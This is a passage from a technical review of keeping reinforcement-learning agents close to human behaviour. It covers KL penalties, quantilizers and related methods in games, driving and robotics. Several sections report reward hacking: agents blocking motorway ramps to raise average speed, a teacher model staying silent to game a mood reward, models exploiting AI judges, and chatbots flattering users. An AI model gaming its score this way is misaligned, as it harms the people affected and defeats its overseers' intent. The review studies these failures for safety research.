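If the anchor assigns an action zero probability, the action's weight is zero however high its value is. In practice, a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the action is penalized rather than ruled out. At β = 0.1, an action with an anchor probability of one in a million is as likely as one with an anchor probability of 0.8 if its value is 1.36 higher.

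The exclusion also depends on the order of the two policies in the formula. Some studies, including the driving studies below, use KL(τ‖π), which averages over the anchor's actions instead of the agent's. This version becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that people take, but it has no term for an action people never take. With this penalty, the agent in the example would choose the second action 45%, 65% and 92% of the time at the three penalty strengths. If the example also had a third action that people never take, with a value of 2, the agent would choose it 40% of the time at β = 1 under the reversed penalty and never under the original one.

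### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent could plan ahead and still play like a person. For chess they used Maia, a set of existing models trained on about ten million games per rating band to predict online players' moves. Maia picks a move without looking ahead, so they added Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations and favours moves that lead to good positions. One setting controls how closely the search keeps to the model, and mathematically it acts much like β. For Go they trained their own model on about 73,000 professional games.

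The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly, with 50 simulated continuations per move. The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points.

| Players predicted | Model alone | Setting 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
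| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Moderate search improved the predictions in every row, but search that departed too far from the model made them worse. For stronger chess players, the best setting was lower and the predictions improved more. An earlier study had found that search harmed Maia's predictions, but it used the settings of a standard chess engine.

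These gains were about one percentage point at most, much smaller than the gains in strength. With some settings, the agents won more than 90% of games against the model alone while still predicting people's moves better than it did. Both sides picked moves at random according to their probabilities, so the model sometimes played moves to which it gave a low probability, which probably widened the gap. The researchers didn't test the agents against people.

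Tree search doesn't work for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe, because everyone submits orders at the same time. Jacob and colleagues wrote a new algorithm, piKL, which looks for an equilibrium in which each player maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. Players in this version can't talk to each other, but they can cooperate through their moves.

At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. Each agent played against six copies of the imitation model, and piKL got about a fifth of the points, compared with an equal share of one seventh. At β = 0.001, piKL predicted human orders less well than the imitation model but beat search without a penalty by roughly 5% on score and 6% on prediction. Two earlier reinforcement-learning agents predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of orders.

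These penalty strengths look tiny because a whole game is worth at most 1. If one set of orders raises the expected score by 0.01, β = 0.1 makes it about 10% more likely relative to the alternative, while β = 0.001 makes it 22,000 times as likely.

The chess search corresponds to the reversed penalty, and piKL uses the original one. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

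### Why strength and fidelity can rise together

Weakening the human term can make an agent more human-like. The human reward here is closeness to the anchor, whereas the researchers measured accuracy against real people. With perfect optimisation, raising w never lowers the human reward, and the agent moves away from the anchor as β falls. If the anchor is wrong about people, some of that movement can be towards them.

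Strong chess players calculate several moves ahead, which is hard to learn by predicting one move at a time. Jacob and colleagues note that, from lower to higher ratings, the Maia models improve by much less than the players they copy. The model of players rated 1900 to 1999 seems to play below their level except in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate. Adding search to the model makes up for some of the missing calculation.

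Suppose strong players play a tactical move 60% of the time, but the anchor gives it a probability of only 40% and a quieter move 60%. Search scores the tactical move 0.1 higher. At β = 0.12, the agent plays it about 60% of the time, as strong players do. At β = 0.02, the agent plays it 99% of the time, which is stronger but less human. This would produce the rise and fall in the chess table.

The weakest Maia models, by contrast, seem to play better than the people they copy, because averaging over many players removes their individual mistakes. Making these models stronger doesn't bring them closer to those players, which may be why search helped so little at a rating of 1100.

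In Diplomacy, piKL matched the imitation model's accuracy in predicting human actions but didn't clearly exceed it. So when the imitation model is imperfect, an agent kept close to it can improve on both task reward and accuracy, but isn't guaranteed to.

### Different penalties for different people

Using a single β assumes that all players are equally willing to depart from common practice. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) introduced Diplodocus, an agent that instead assumes each player's β is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. It therefore prepares for some opponents who play much like the anchor and others who mostly pursue points.

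Diplodocus chooses its own orders with β = 0.0001, because the best reply to human players may not be what a human would play. On the first turn, it uses β = 0.01 instead, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

Bakhtin and colleagues held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The table ranks players by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Elo is a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents. The ± figures are standard errors.

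| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus, trained with stronger penalties | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus, trained with a wider range of penalties | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| Agent trained to beat the imitation model | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| Agent trained without human data | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than the sixth-place agent. The gap between Diplodocus and the agent without human data is much clearer. The latter used a method that had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with.

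Games between agents give better evidence of the penalty's effect than the tournament, which doesn't separate that effect from the effect of having human data. In those games, an agent that started from human imitation and then trained without a penalty scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, with standard errors of one percentage point.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The researchers modelled people of different skill by varying the penalty for departing from human play, using strengths of around 1, 2, 5 and 10. Hanabi scores run up to 25, so these would be 0.04 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained an agent to partner those models, with a weaker penalty.

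In single games with 56 people of mixed ability, this agent averaged 17.2 points, compared with 16.7 for an agent trained, without penalties, to partner a plain imitation model. The difference is well within the noise. In repeated games with experts, this agent averaged 22.2 points compared with 21.2 (p = 0.097), and 32% of its games were perfect compared with 23% (p = 0.058). The results with experts favour the penalties but are not conclusive.

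### Driving close to human drivers

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, varied the weight. They trained simulated cars on (1 − λ) times the ordinary training objective plus λ times a KL penalty, so their λ is w. A car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and no other reward. The reference policy for the KL penalty came from 30 minutes of human driving.

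The sweep covered nine weights from 0.001 to 0.2, and 0.06 gave the best overall results. As the weight increased, the cars left the road more often because they copied more of the anchor's mistakes. Because the sweep stopped at 0.2, it doesn't show what happens when imitation outweighs the task.

A weight of 0.06 can still produce a large penalty, because the divergence it multiplies has no upper limit. If the anchor gives an action a 100% chance and the agent gives it 1%, the divergence is 4.6. The penalty applies at every such step, while the car receives the goal reward only once.

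The next table compares three agents in two tests on 10,000 new traffic scenes. In the first, every car used the same policy. In the second, the agent drove one car among recordings of human drivers, which couldn't react to it.

| Agent | Reached goal, among copies | Collided, among copies | Reached goal, among recorded people | Collided, among recorded people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor alone | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |
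| No penalty | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Penalty, w = 0.06 | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty made little difference to how often cars reached their goals when copies of the agent drove the other cars, but it nearly halved collisions with recorded human drivers. On the training scenes, it also cut the average distance from the human driver's path from 1.32 to 0.54. The advantage among copies may be luck, because when Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated training from ten random starts on fewer scenes, apparently with copies in the other cars, agents trained with the penalty collided slightly more often than those trained without it (5.0% against 3.3%).

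In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues fixed the weight at about 0.07 and varied the amount of human data instead. This table shows results among recorded people.

| Human data for the anchor | Anchor alone, safe arrivals | Trained agent, safe arrivals | Trained agent, at-fault collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 96.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 24.2% | 94.1% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 37.1% | 96.8% | 0.7% |
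| 3 hours | 53.8% | 97.3% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 66.6% | 97.6% | 0.8% |

The anchor got much better with more data, but the agent hardly changed after 30 minutes of data. Apparently the anchor only has to be a rough model of how people drive, and reinforcement learning corrects most of its errors. Difficult traffic remains a weakness, with the at-fault collision rate rising to 2.1–2.8% on the 200 hardest interactive scenes.

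The imitation penalty also slowed the cars down. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, so the cars without the penalty rushed, finishing in 3.8 seconds on average. With the penalty they took 6.4 seconds, left larger gaps and gave way at junctions, although no reward had been written for patience. Their average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6.

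### Imitating movement

A KL penalty needs a record of human actions. Motion capture records the positions of a person's joints but not the commands that would make a simulated body move the same way. *DeepMimic* therefore rewards the agent for matching the recorded poses. Adversarial motion priors, a later method, keep the weighted sum but replace the hand-written comparison of poses with a network trained to distinguish the agent's movements from the recordings.

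In *Towards Context-Aware Human-like Pointing Gestures with RL Motion Imitation*, Deichler, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to a simulated person who points at targets. They kept the weights from the original work, but they did train one *DeepMimic* agent on 16 recordings with imitation alone and another with an added reward for pointing accurately.

The added reward made the pointing worse. The average best score on 12 new targets fell from 0.52 to 0.44, where perfect alignment earns 0.63. By the reward formula, those scores correspond to errors of roughly 21 and 38 degrees. With perfect optimisation, giving weight to a reward can't lower that reward on the training targets, so either training failed or the skill didn't carry over to new targets. Training failure seems likely, because both agents' arm movements were, by the study's measure, more than ten times as jerky as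 those of agents trained on 4 or 32 recordings.

The two rewards also conflict to some extent. Deichler and colleagues found that people don't line up their forearms exactly with what they point at, so an agent that earned the full task reward would not point the way people do.

The agent with adversarial motion priors had the best pointing score, 0.58, and the smoothest movements. But it learned only to raise its arm, not to lower it, and it had trained on the test targets, so this comparison can't show which method is better.

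### Limiting the choice of actions

Another approach is to limit the agent to a small set of human movements and train it on the task reward alone, with no human-imitation reward or weight. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress short sequences of recorded human actions, usually nine steps long, into a limited set of codes. At each decision the agent picks a code, and the network turns it into a sequence of actions suited to the current situation.

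Restricting the agent to a set of human movements resembles a KL penalty whose reference policy gives zero probability to everything outside that set. Unlike that penalty, the restriction doesn't favour common human movements over rare ones.

The experiments used a simulated robot hand that opened a door, hammered a nail, turned a pen and moved a ball, with 25 human demonstrations of each task. The similarity score below compares the agent's sequence of positions with human examples. A score of 1 means the agent's sequence is as close to the human examples as they are to each other, and 0 means it is no closer than random movement.

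| Learning method | Similarity, free choice | Similarity, menu | Success, free choice | Success, menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | 0.21 | 0.63 | 14% | 39% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 0.56 | 19% | 28% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 0.56 | 68% | 52% |

The menu made all three learning methods more human-like. It also improved the two weaker methods' performance on the task, probably because choosing among a few useful movements is easier than controlling every joint. The strongest method succeeded less often, mostly because of hammering, where its success rate fell from 100% to 56%. A menu can exclude a good solution, just as a KL penalty can, and the designer has no weight to adjust if performance drops too much.

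*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) built the menu in two stages, first sorting movements into small groups and then combining those into larger ones. With RLPD, similarity rose to 0.62 and success to 61%, still below the unrestricted agent's 68%. With IQL, average success rose from 39% to 68%, but about three quarters of that gain came from hammering.

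### How should likeness be measured?

Predicting human actions is a test that is easy to run and repeat, but it only covers situations that people reached. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's anchor matched 97 to 99% of the recorded actions it was trained on, but when it drove by itself, it reached its goal only about half the time. A small error puts the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next error is likely to be larger. Coarse controls explain part of the shortfall, since even replaying the recorded actions often missed the goal.

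Accuracy also counts only the model's most likely action. Suppose people turn left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. A model that always turns left and a model that copies these proportions both score 60%, although the first never turns right. Jacob and colleagues therefore checked the probabilities of all moves, and found that search improved those too after they adjusted its output.

Comparing whole routes or movements avoids both problems, but the result still depends on what the measure includes. A model can drive realistically on average and still make rare, serious mistakes. On a standard test of realism, the 2026 driving agent scored 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data. An imitation model trained on 52 days of data scored 0.755 but caused more than twice as many collisions.

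Guo and colleagues asked 19 people to watch pairs of videos, one showing a human demonstration and the other an agent, and pick the human. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the agent half the time.

| Agent | Chosen as the human, free choice | Chosen as the human, menu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | 13% | 32% |
| SAC | 19% | 34% |
| RLPD | 24% | 39% |
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | – |

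The menu made agents more human-like according to both the similarity scores and the judges, but the two differed on which agents were most human-like. Among the three unrestricted agents, IQL had the highest similarity score but fooled the judges least often. The judges' comments suggest they noticed details that an average can hide. The unrestricted RLPD agent nearly always opened the door, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand, and one judge complained that the hand was "glitching" through the handle.

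In a second test, judges compared agents with each other as well as with people. Human demonstrations won 74% of their comparisons and the RLPD agent with a menu won 71%, which Guo and colleagues describe as comparable. But the two faced different sets of opponents, many of them obviously artificial. When judges compared this agent directly with a person, they picked the person 61% of the time. With about 76 answers, the margin of error is roughly 11 points, so this is fairly weak evidence that judges could tell the two apart.

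The judges in the 2026 study by Luqman and colleagues chose the two-stage RLPD agent over the person 43% of the time, compared with 37% for the earlier version. There were 22 judges and ten agents, so each percentage is probably based on about 50 answers, too few to show a difference between the two versions. The researchers ranked 25 runs of each agent by success and human-likeness and showed clips only from the top five. This treats the agents equally, but it tests how human they look in their best runs. A designer who wants every simulated player to be believable would need to show judges clips from randomly chosen runs.

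## Does staying close to human behaviour protect against a badly chosen score?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulation in which agents controlled a few of the cars on a busy motorway and were trained to raise the average speed of all the traffic. The agents blocked the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic move freely and raised the average speed, but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

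Average speed is a reasonable score for ordinary driving, where faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. This no longer holds when a car stops on a ramp and stays there, which human drivers hardly ever do. If flawed scores generally do most harm when they lead an agent into unusual behaviour, a human-imitation reward could prevent much of that harm by penalising such behaviour.

### Quantilizers

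The clearest formal version of this idea is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by their score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, favouring actions that people take more often. At q = 1 the agent imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it takes the highest-scoring action that a person might take. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked any particular apple.

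Write D(a) for the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer does. The top fraction has a total human probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies the probabilities inside it by 1/q to make them add up to 1. Actions outside it get zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever is left. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it is for a person:

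Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times a person's. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to join the motorway. The one with the highest score blocks the ramp and causes other drivers 1,000 minutes of delay, while the rest cause none.

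| Agent | Chance of blocking the ramp | Expected delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person (q = 1) | 0.1% | 1 minute |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 10 minutes |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 100 minutes |
| Highest score | 100% | 1,000 minutes |

The proof allows the score to overrate an action but not to underrate it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the bound to scores that also leave out benefits, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. Suppose 90% of human actions have a hidden benefit of 1, meaning one the score leaves out, and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 9. These cancel, so people do no net harm on average. But if the harmful actions have the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer always picks one of them and does 9 units of harm. If hidden benefits and harms could be any size, only pure imitation would have a guarantee.

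The bound also covers only a single choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Risk could build up with each choice, since an agent that picks from the top half ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as it is for a person. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but the designer still has to choose q, which requires some idea of how much harm people already do. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate that.

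A weighted sum gives no such guarantee if the agent always takes the action with the highest total. In the example, an agent that always blocks the ramp does so 1,000 times as often as people do, and if people chose equally often among a million actions, the factor could be a million. Carey concludes that when actions vary continuously, such agents can do unlimited harm. In the arousal experiments, Go-Explore also settles on one fixed route, so the quantilizer bound doesn't cover them.

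A KL penalty is closer to a quantilizer because it leaves some randomness in the policy. For a single decision with scores between 0 and 1, the best policy multiplies each human probability by at most exp(1/β), so its expected harm is at most exp(1/β) times a person's. This bound is 7.4 times at β = 0.5 and 22,026 times at β = 0.1. Within ordinary behaviour, the penalty doesn't correct the score. *GARDO* (2025) points out that if the anchor gives two outputs the same probability, the agent's preference between them depends only on the flawed score.

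Carey tested quantilizers by training networks to copy only the highest-scoring human recordings. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep hopping and cover ground. Another rewarded a car for being far to the right, when it was supposed to reach a finish line. The third was a pinball game in which players could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning exploited all three scores, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure.

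They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Only pinball met the condition for the bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee better results than imitation, and with only 380 pinball recordings, a small q leaves few to learn from.

### When the anchor is only a prediction

So far we have assumed that the designer knows what people would do, but an anchor policy only predicts it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable agent can exploit the difference between the prediction and what people would actually do.

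Training penalises a predictor heavily for giving almost no probability to something a person did, but only lightly for giving some probability to something nobody would do. Suppose nobody ever blocks the ramp and the predictor gives it a 5% chance. The divergence that training minimises, KL(people‖predictor), is only 0.05. An agent that copies the predictor will also block the ramp 5% of the time and receive no penalty, although its divergence from real people, KL(agent‖people), is infinite.

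The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people act and favours those with short programs. Any such hypothesis can be amended with the clause "after event E, act so as to get a high score". If E has never happened, the recordings fit both versions equally well, so the predictor can favour the original only because it is shorter. If the clause adds 20 bits, the amended version gets about a millionth of the original's weight. Once E happens, the agent can pursue the score indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the predictor of about 14 nats.

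More data helps very little. As data accumulates, more simple events have already happened, so the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extraordinarily slowly.

The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy with a small KL divergence exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. It also applies to a predictor that no computer can run exactly. For the result to matter in practice, the agent must be capable enough to find the policy, its KL budget must be large enough to allow the switch, and a near-maximal score must be bad.

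Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral, which served as the anchor and also played a student. The agent played a teacher and received a reward between 0 and 1 after each student reply, based on how positive the reply sounded. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a KL budget of 20, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges were short, so the agent could fit in more of them. Most of its KL divergence from the anchor came in the first few turns, because after several silences the anchor also gave further silence a higher probability. With a budget of 10, the agent had moderate success moving in the same direction. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons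 with the budget-20 agents and 85% with the budget-10 agents.

A KL divergence of 10 corresponds roughly to something the anchor would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. The experiment therefore supports the claim that predictors assign too high a probability to simple behaviour that is unlike a human's. They acknowledge that it doesn't test whether high-scoring behaviour is generally simple.

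One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic anchor. Suppose three plausible models of people give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0. An ordinary predictor averages them, but the pessimistic one uses the lowest, which rules the action out. If one of the models is correct, staying close to this anchor means staying at least as close to real people. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an anchor for a large model.

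### When the score can be wildly wrong

A KL penalty can fail even with a perfect anchor. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the score into the true value of an outcome and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

The result depends on how rare large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case an agent can act like a person nearly all the time and very occasionally do something with an enormous, mistaken score. Suppose an agent makes errors above t happen with probability 1/t, which adds at least about 1 to its average score. The KL cost depends on how often people produce such errors:

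| Size of error, t | Agent's chance of it | KL cost if people's chance is 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL cost if people's chance is e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, the agent can raise its score by any amount while keeping the KL penalty arbitrarily small, by relying on rarer and larger errors. The true value of the resulting policies stays near the human baseline, provided that the true value isn't heavy-tailed too. "Catastrophic" here means that the higher score brings no real benefit, which is milder than the word suggests.

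Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. They think the independence condition fails in practice, since whatever earns a mistaken score may also make the output worse.

They tested two open reward models, which score chatbot replies, and found mostly light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. Using the highest-scoring example 1% of the time would have given a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find a worse example, but this failure doesn't seem to explain the reward hacking seen in language models today.

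Keeping the score within a fixed range prevents this failure, because no error can be very large. The rewards in *Endless Runner* range from 0 to 1, so they are safe from it. However, a limit can introduce a new mistake. If a designer caps the reward of a share-trading agent, all losses beyond the limit count the same, so the agent has no incentive to make a huge loss smaller unless it can bring the loss back within the limit.

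### Comparing situations instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often the agent and the anchor reach each situation, rather than comparing their action probabilities. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the score rewarded saving money on insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the anchor's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the situations visited would discourage this.

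They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ². Suppose the agent takes an action in some situation ρ times as often as the anchor does. KL averages log ρ over the agent's experience, and χ² averages ρ − 1. If the agent spends 1% of its time on something the anchor spends 0.001% of its time on, ρ is 1,000, which adds 0.07 to KL and 10 to χ².

The argument for this penalty starts from the correlation r between the score and the true reward under the anchor policy. If the agent never does anything the anchor never does, then

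true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the anchor, in standard deviations of the anchor's rewards. Suppose r = 0.8 and the agent raises its score by 1. If χ² is 1.25, the true reward has risen by at least 0.41. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a bound like this, because a small change in one decision can lead anywhere.

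Their experiments compare the penalties using a true reward that the agent never saw during training. The table gives the median over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato-watering grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed score, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
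| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Either penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. The χ² penalty also allowed more improvement, most clearly in glucose control, where there was no improvement with the KL penalty. In the pandemic task, even the χ² penalty allowed only about a tenth of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, penalising situations is the same as penalising actions, and χ² did only slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81).

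Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a designer can't do. They also found that the original method trained its network for estimating ρ too little. This network learns to distinguish the agent's experience from the anchor's. As a result, the agent still visited some situations that the anchor never reached, and training the network longer reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues' own method trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with r. In the example where χ² was 1.25, it raises the guaranteed gain from 0.41 to 0.5.

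### Is there always a penalty strength that works?

A penalty has to be strong enough to rule out exploits but weak enough to allow real improvement. Suppose a safe policy scores 1, a better policy scores 3 at a distance of 2 from the safe one, and an exploit scores 10 at a distance of 4. The penalty per unit of distance must be below 1 for the better policy to beat the safe one and above 3.5 for it to beat the exploit, so no penalty makes the better policy come out ahead of both.

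Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for such a penalty in four grid worlds, using distances between the situations visited. They tried two kinds of divergence and two ways of adding randomness to the policies, with ten training runs of each. In one grid world, where a switch makes worthless rocks give more reward than diamonds, no run had a suitable penalty strength. In tomato watering, 0 to 30% of runs had one, depending on the method. The share was highest, at 40 to 100%, in a world where the supervisor is sometimes absent.

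This is compatible with the good tomato-watering result in the table above, because the two tests had different criteria. Opryshko and colleagues required a policy trained on the true reward to beat two particular alternatives. A penalty that fails this test could still lead to some other policy that is better than the anchor, and Laidlaw and colleagues required only that.

Recent results for language models are mixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model learned to get high scores from a weaker AI judge. KL penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.1 all left similar amounts of reward hacking, as assessed by a stronger judge. The strongest of these penalties is equivalent to w = 0.09, so heavier ones might have helped. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cautions more generally that the penalty limits how far a policy moves, whether or not it is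 moving in the right direction.

Protection also depends on the path training takes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodically replacing the anchor with the current policy. In theory, k rounds of this lead to the same best policy as a single round with penalty strength β/k. In the experiment, both approaches reached similar scores on the flawed reward, but periodic replacement achieved a significantly higher true reward.

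### Would an arousal reward give the same protection?

None of these studies used an affect reward, so it is an inference that their arguments apply to arousal. If they do, staying close to human behaviour would probably give only weak protection against a badly chosen score.

The quantilizer bound and the KL penalty both depend on how likely people are to take an action, and an arousal trace doesn't contain this information. If an agent reaches a place in *Solid Rally* that no player ever visited, it can still get full reward, as long as the nearest moments of human play, however distant, had the right arousal. A KL penalty with a good anchor would heavily penalize the unusual actions that took it there.

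Very different actions can also have the same trace. Carey mentions a boat-racing agent that circled endlessly to hit the same boost instead of finishing the course. An arousal reward would discourage this only if the lookup matched the circling boat to moments that players found too dull or too exciting for that point in the race. If it matched them to players hitting a boost in a normal race, the agent might lose no arousal reward.

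The protection also depends on how much imitation reward the agent can lose. In *Endless Runner*, the best arousal match was only 0.04 above random play. At w = 0.5, an exploit that raised the task reward by more than 0.04 would therefore outweigh dropping from the best match to the level of random play. At w = 0.75, it would need to raise the task reward by more than 0.12. A KL penalty has no upper limit, so the possible loss isn't capped in this way.

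### Human faults and exploitable feelings

All these safeguards use human behaviour as the standard of safety, so they preserve people's faults and can magnify them. If 5% of drivers speed and speeding earns the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer speeds half the time. This is within its bound, which allows up to ten times the human level of harm.

Keeping an agent close to its anchor can also stop it from behaving better than the anchor. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made a language model rely less on reward hacks than its anchor did. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

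The human reward is also a score, so an agent may exploit it. The silent teacher exploited a reward for the student's mood, and the *Pirates* agent did something similar when it stayed near the start to collect arousal reward. The stress model in the driving experiment might have the same weakness, because a car could find views of the maze for which the network wrongly predicts low stress.

The risk is different when the person is present. Recorded arousal can't change, so a game agent can only look for situations where the lookup is wrong. A chatbot rewarded for its user's mood can change that mood directly, for example by flattering the user or avoiding bad news. A KL penalty may do little to prevent this, because people often flatter each other and a good model of human conversation would produce flattery too.

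## How should the weight be chosen, and what can replace it?

A designer can't choose w from the formula alone, because the effect of w depends on the scale of both rewards and on which policies training can find. But a few measurements narrow the choice.

### A procedure

A designer can start by recording both rewards for random play, for people, and for two agents, one trained only on the task reward and the other only on the human reward, H. In *Endless Runner*, random play and people score almost the same on H (0.75 and 0.77), so improving H would probably help more than choosing a better weight, w.

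The designer can use the two trained agents to make a first estimate of the effective ranges, which in *Endless Runner* balance at w = 0.89. The first sweep can then give the human reward evenly spaced shares of the influence, with w = 0.46, 0.77, 0.89, 0.95 and 0.99 for shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Further weights should go between neighbouring weights whose agents play differently. If the agent plays for points at 0.89 and ignores them at 0.95, the next weight to try is 0.92.

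Researchers should do several training runs at each weight and report the task reward T and the imitation reward H separately. In *Endless Runner*, the blended reward was 0.79 at both w = 0 and w = 1, although one agent earned more than three times the task reward of the other. Researchers should also score every agent under every weight and keep the one that scores best at the chosen weight, even if it was trained at a different one. If agents trained at other weights often outscore the agent trained at the weight being tested, researchers should examine the training method before adjusting w.

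*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a check that takes little compute and can be run before the sweep. The researchers wanted to train a search agent on the quality of its answers plus a bonus for finding useful documents. They applied several bonus weights to 3,840 saved runs and counted how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two runs. They chose 0.25, equivalent to w = 0.2, so that a perfect answer would always outrank a worthless one. The same check would work on saved routes through a game, though it covers only behaviour that some agent has already produced.

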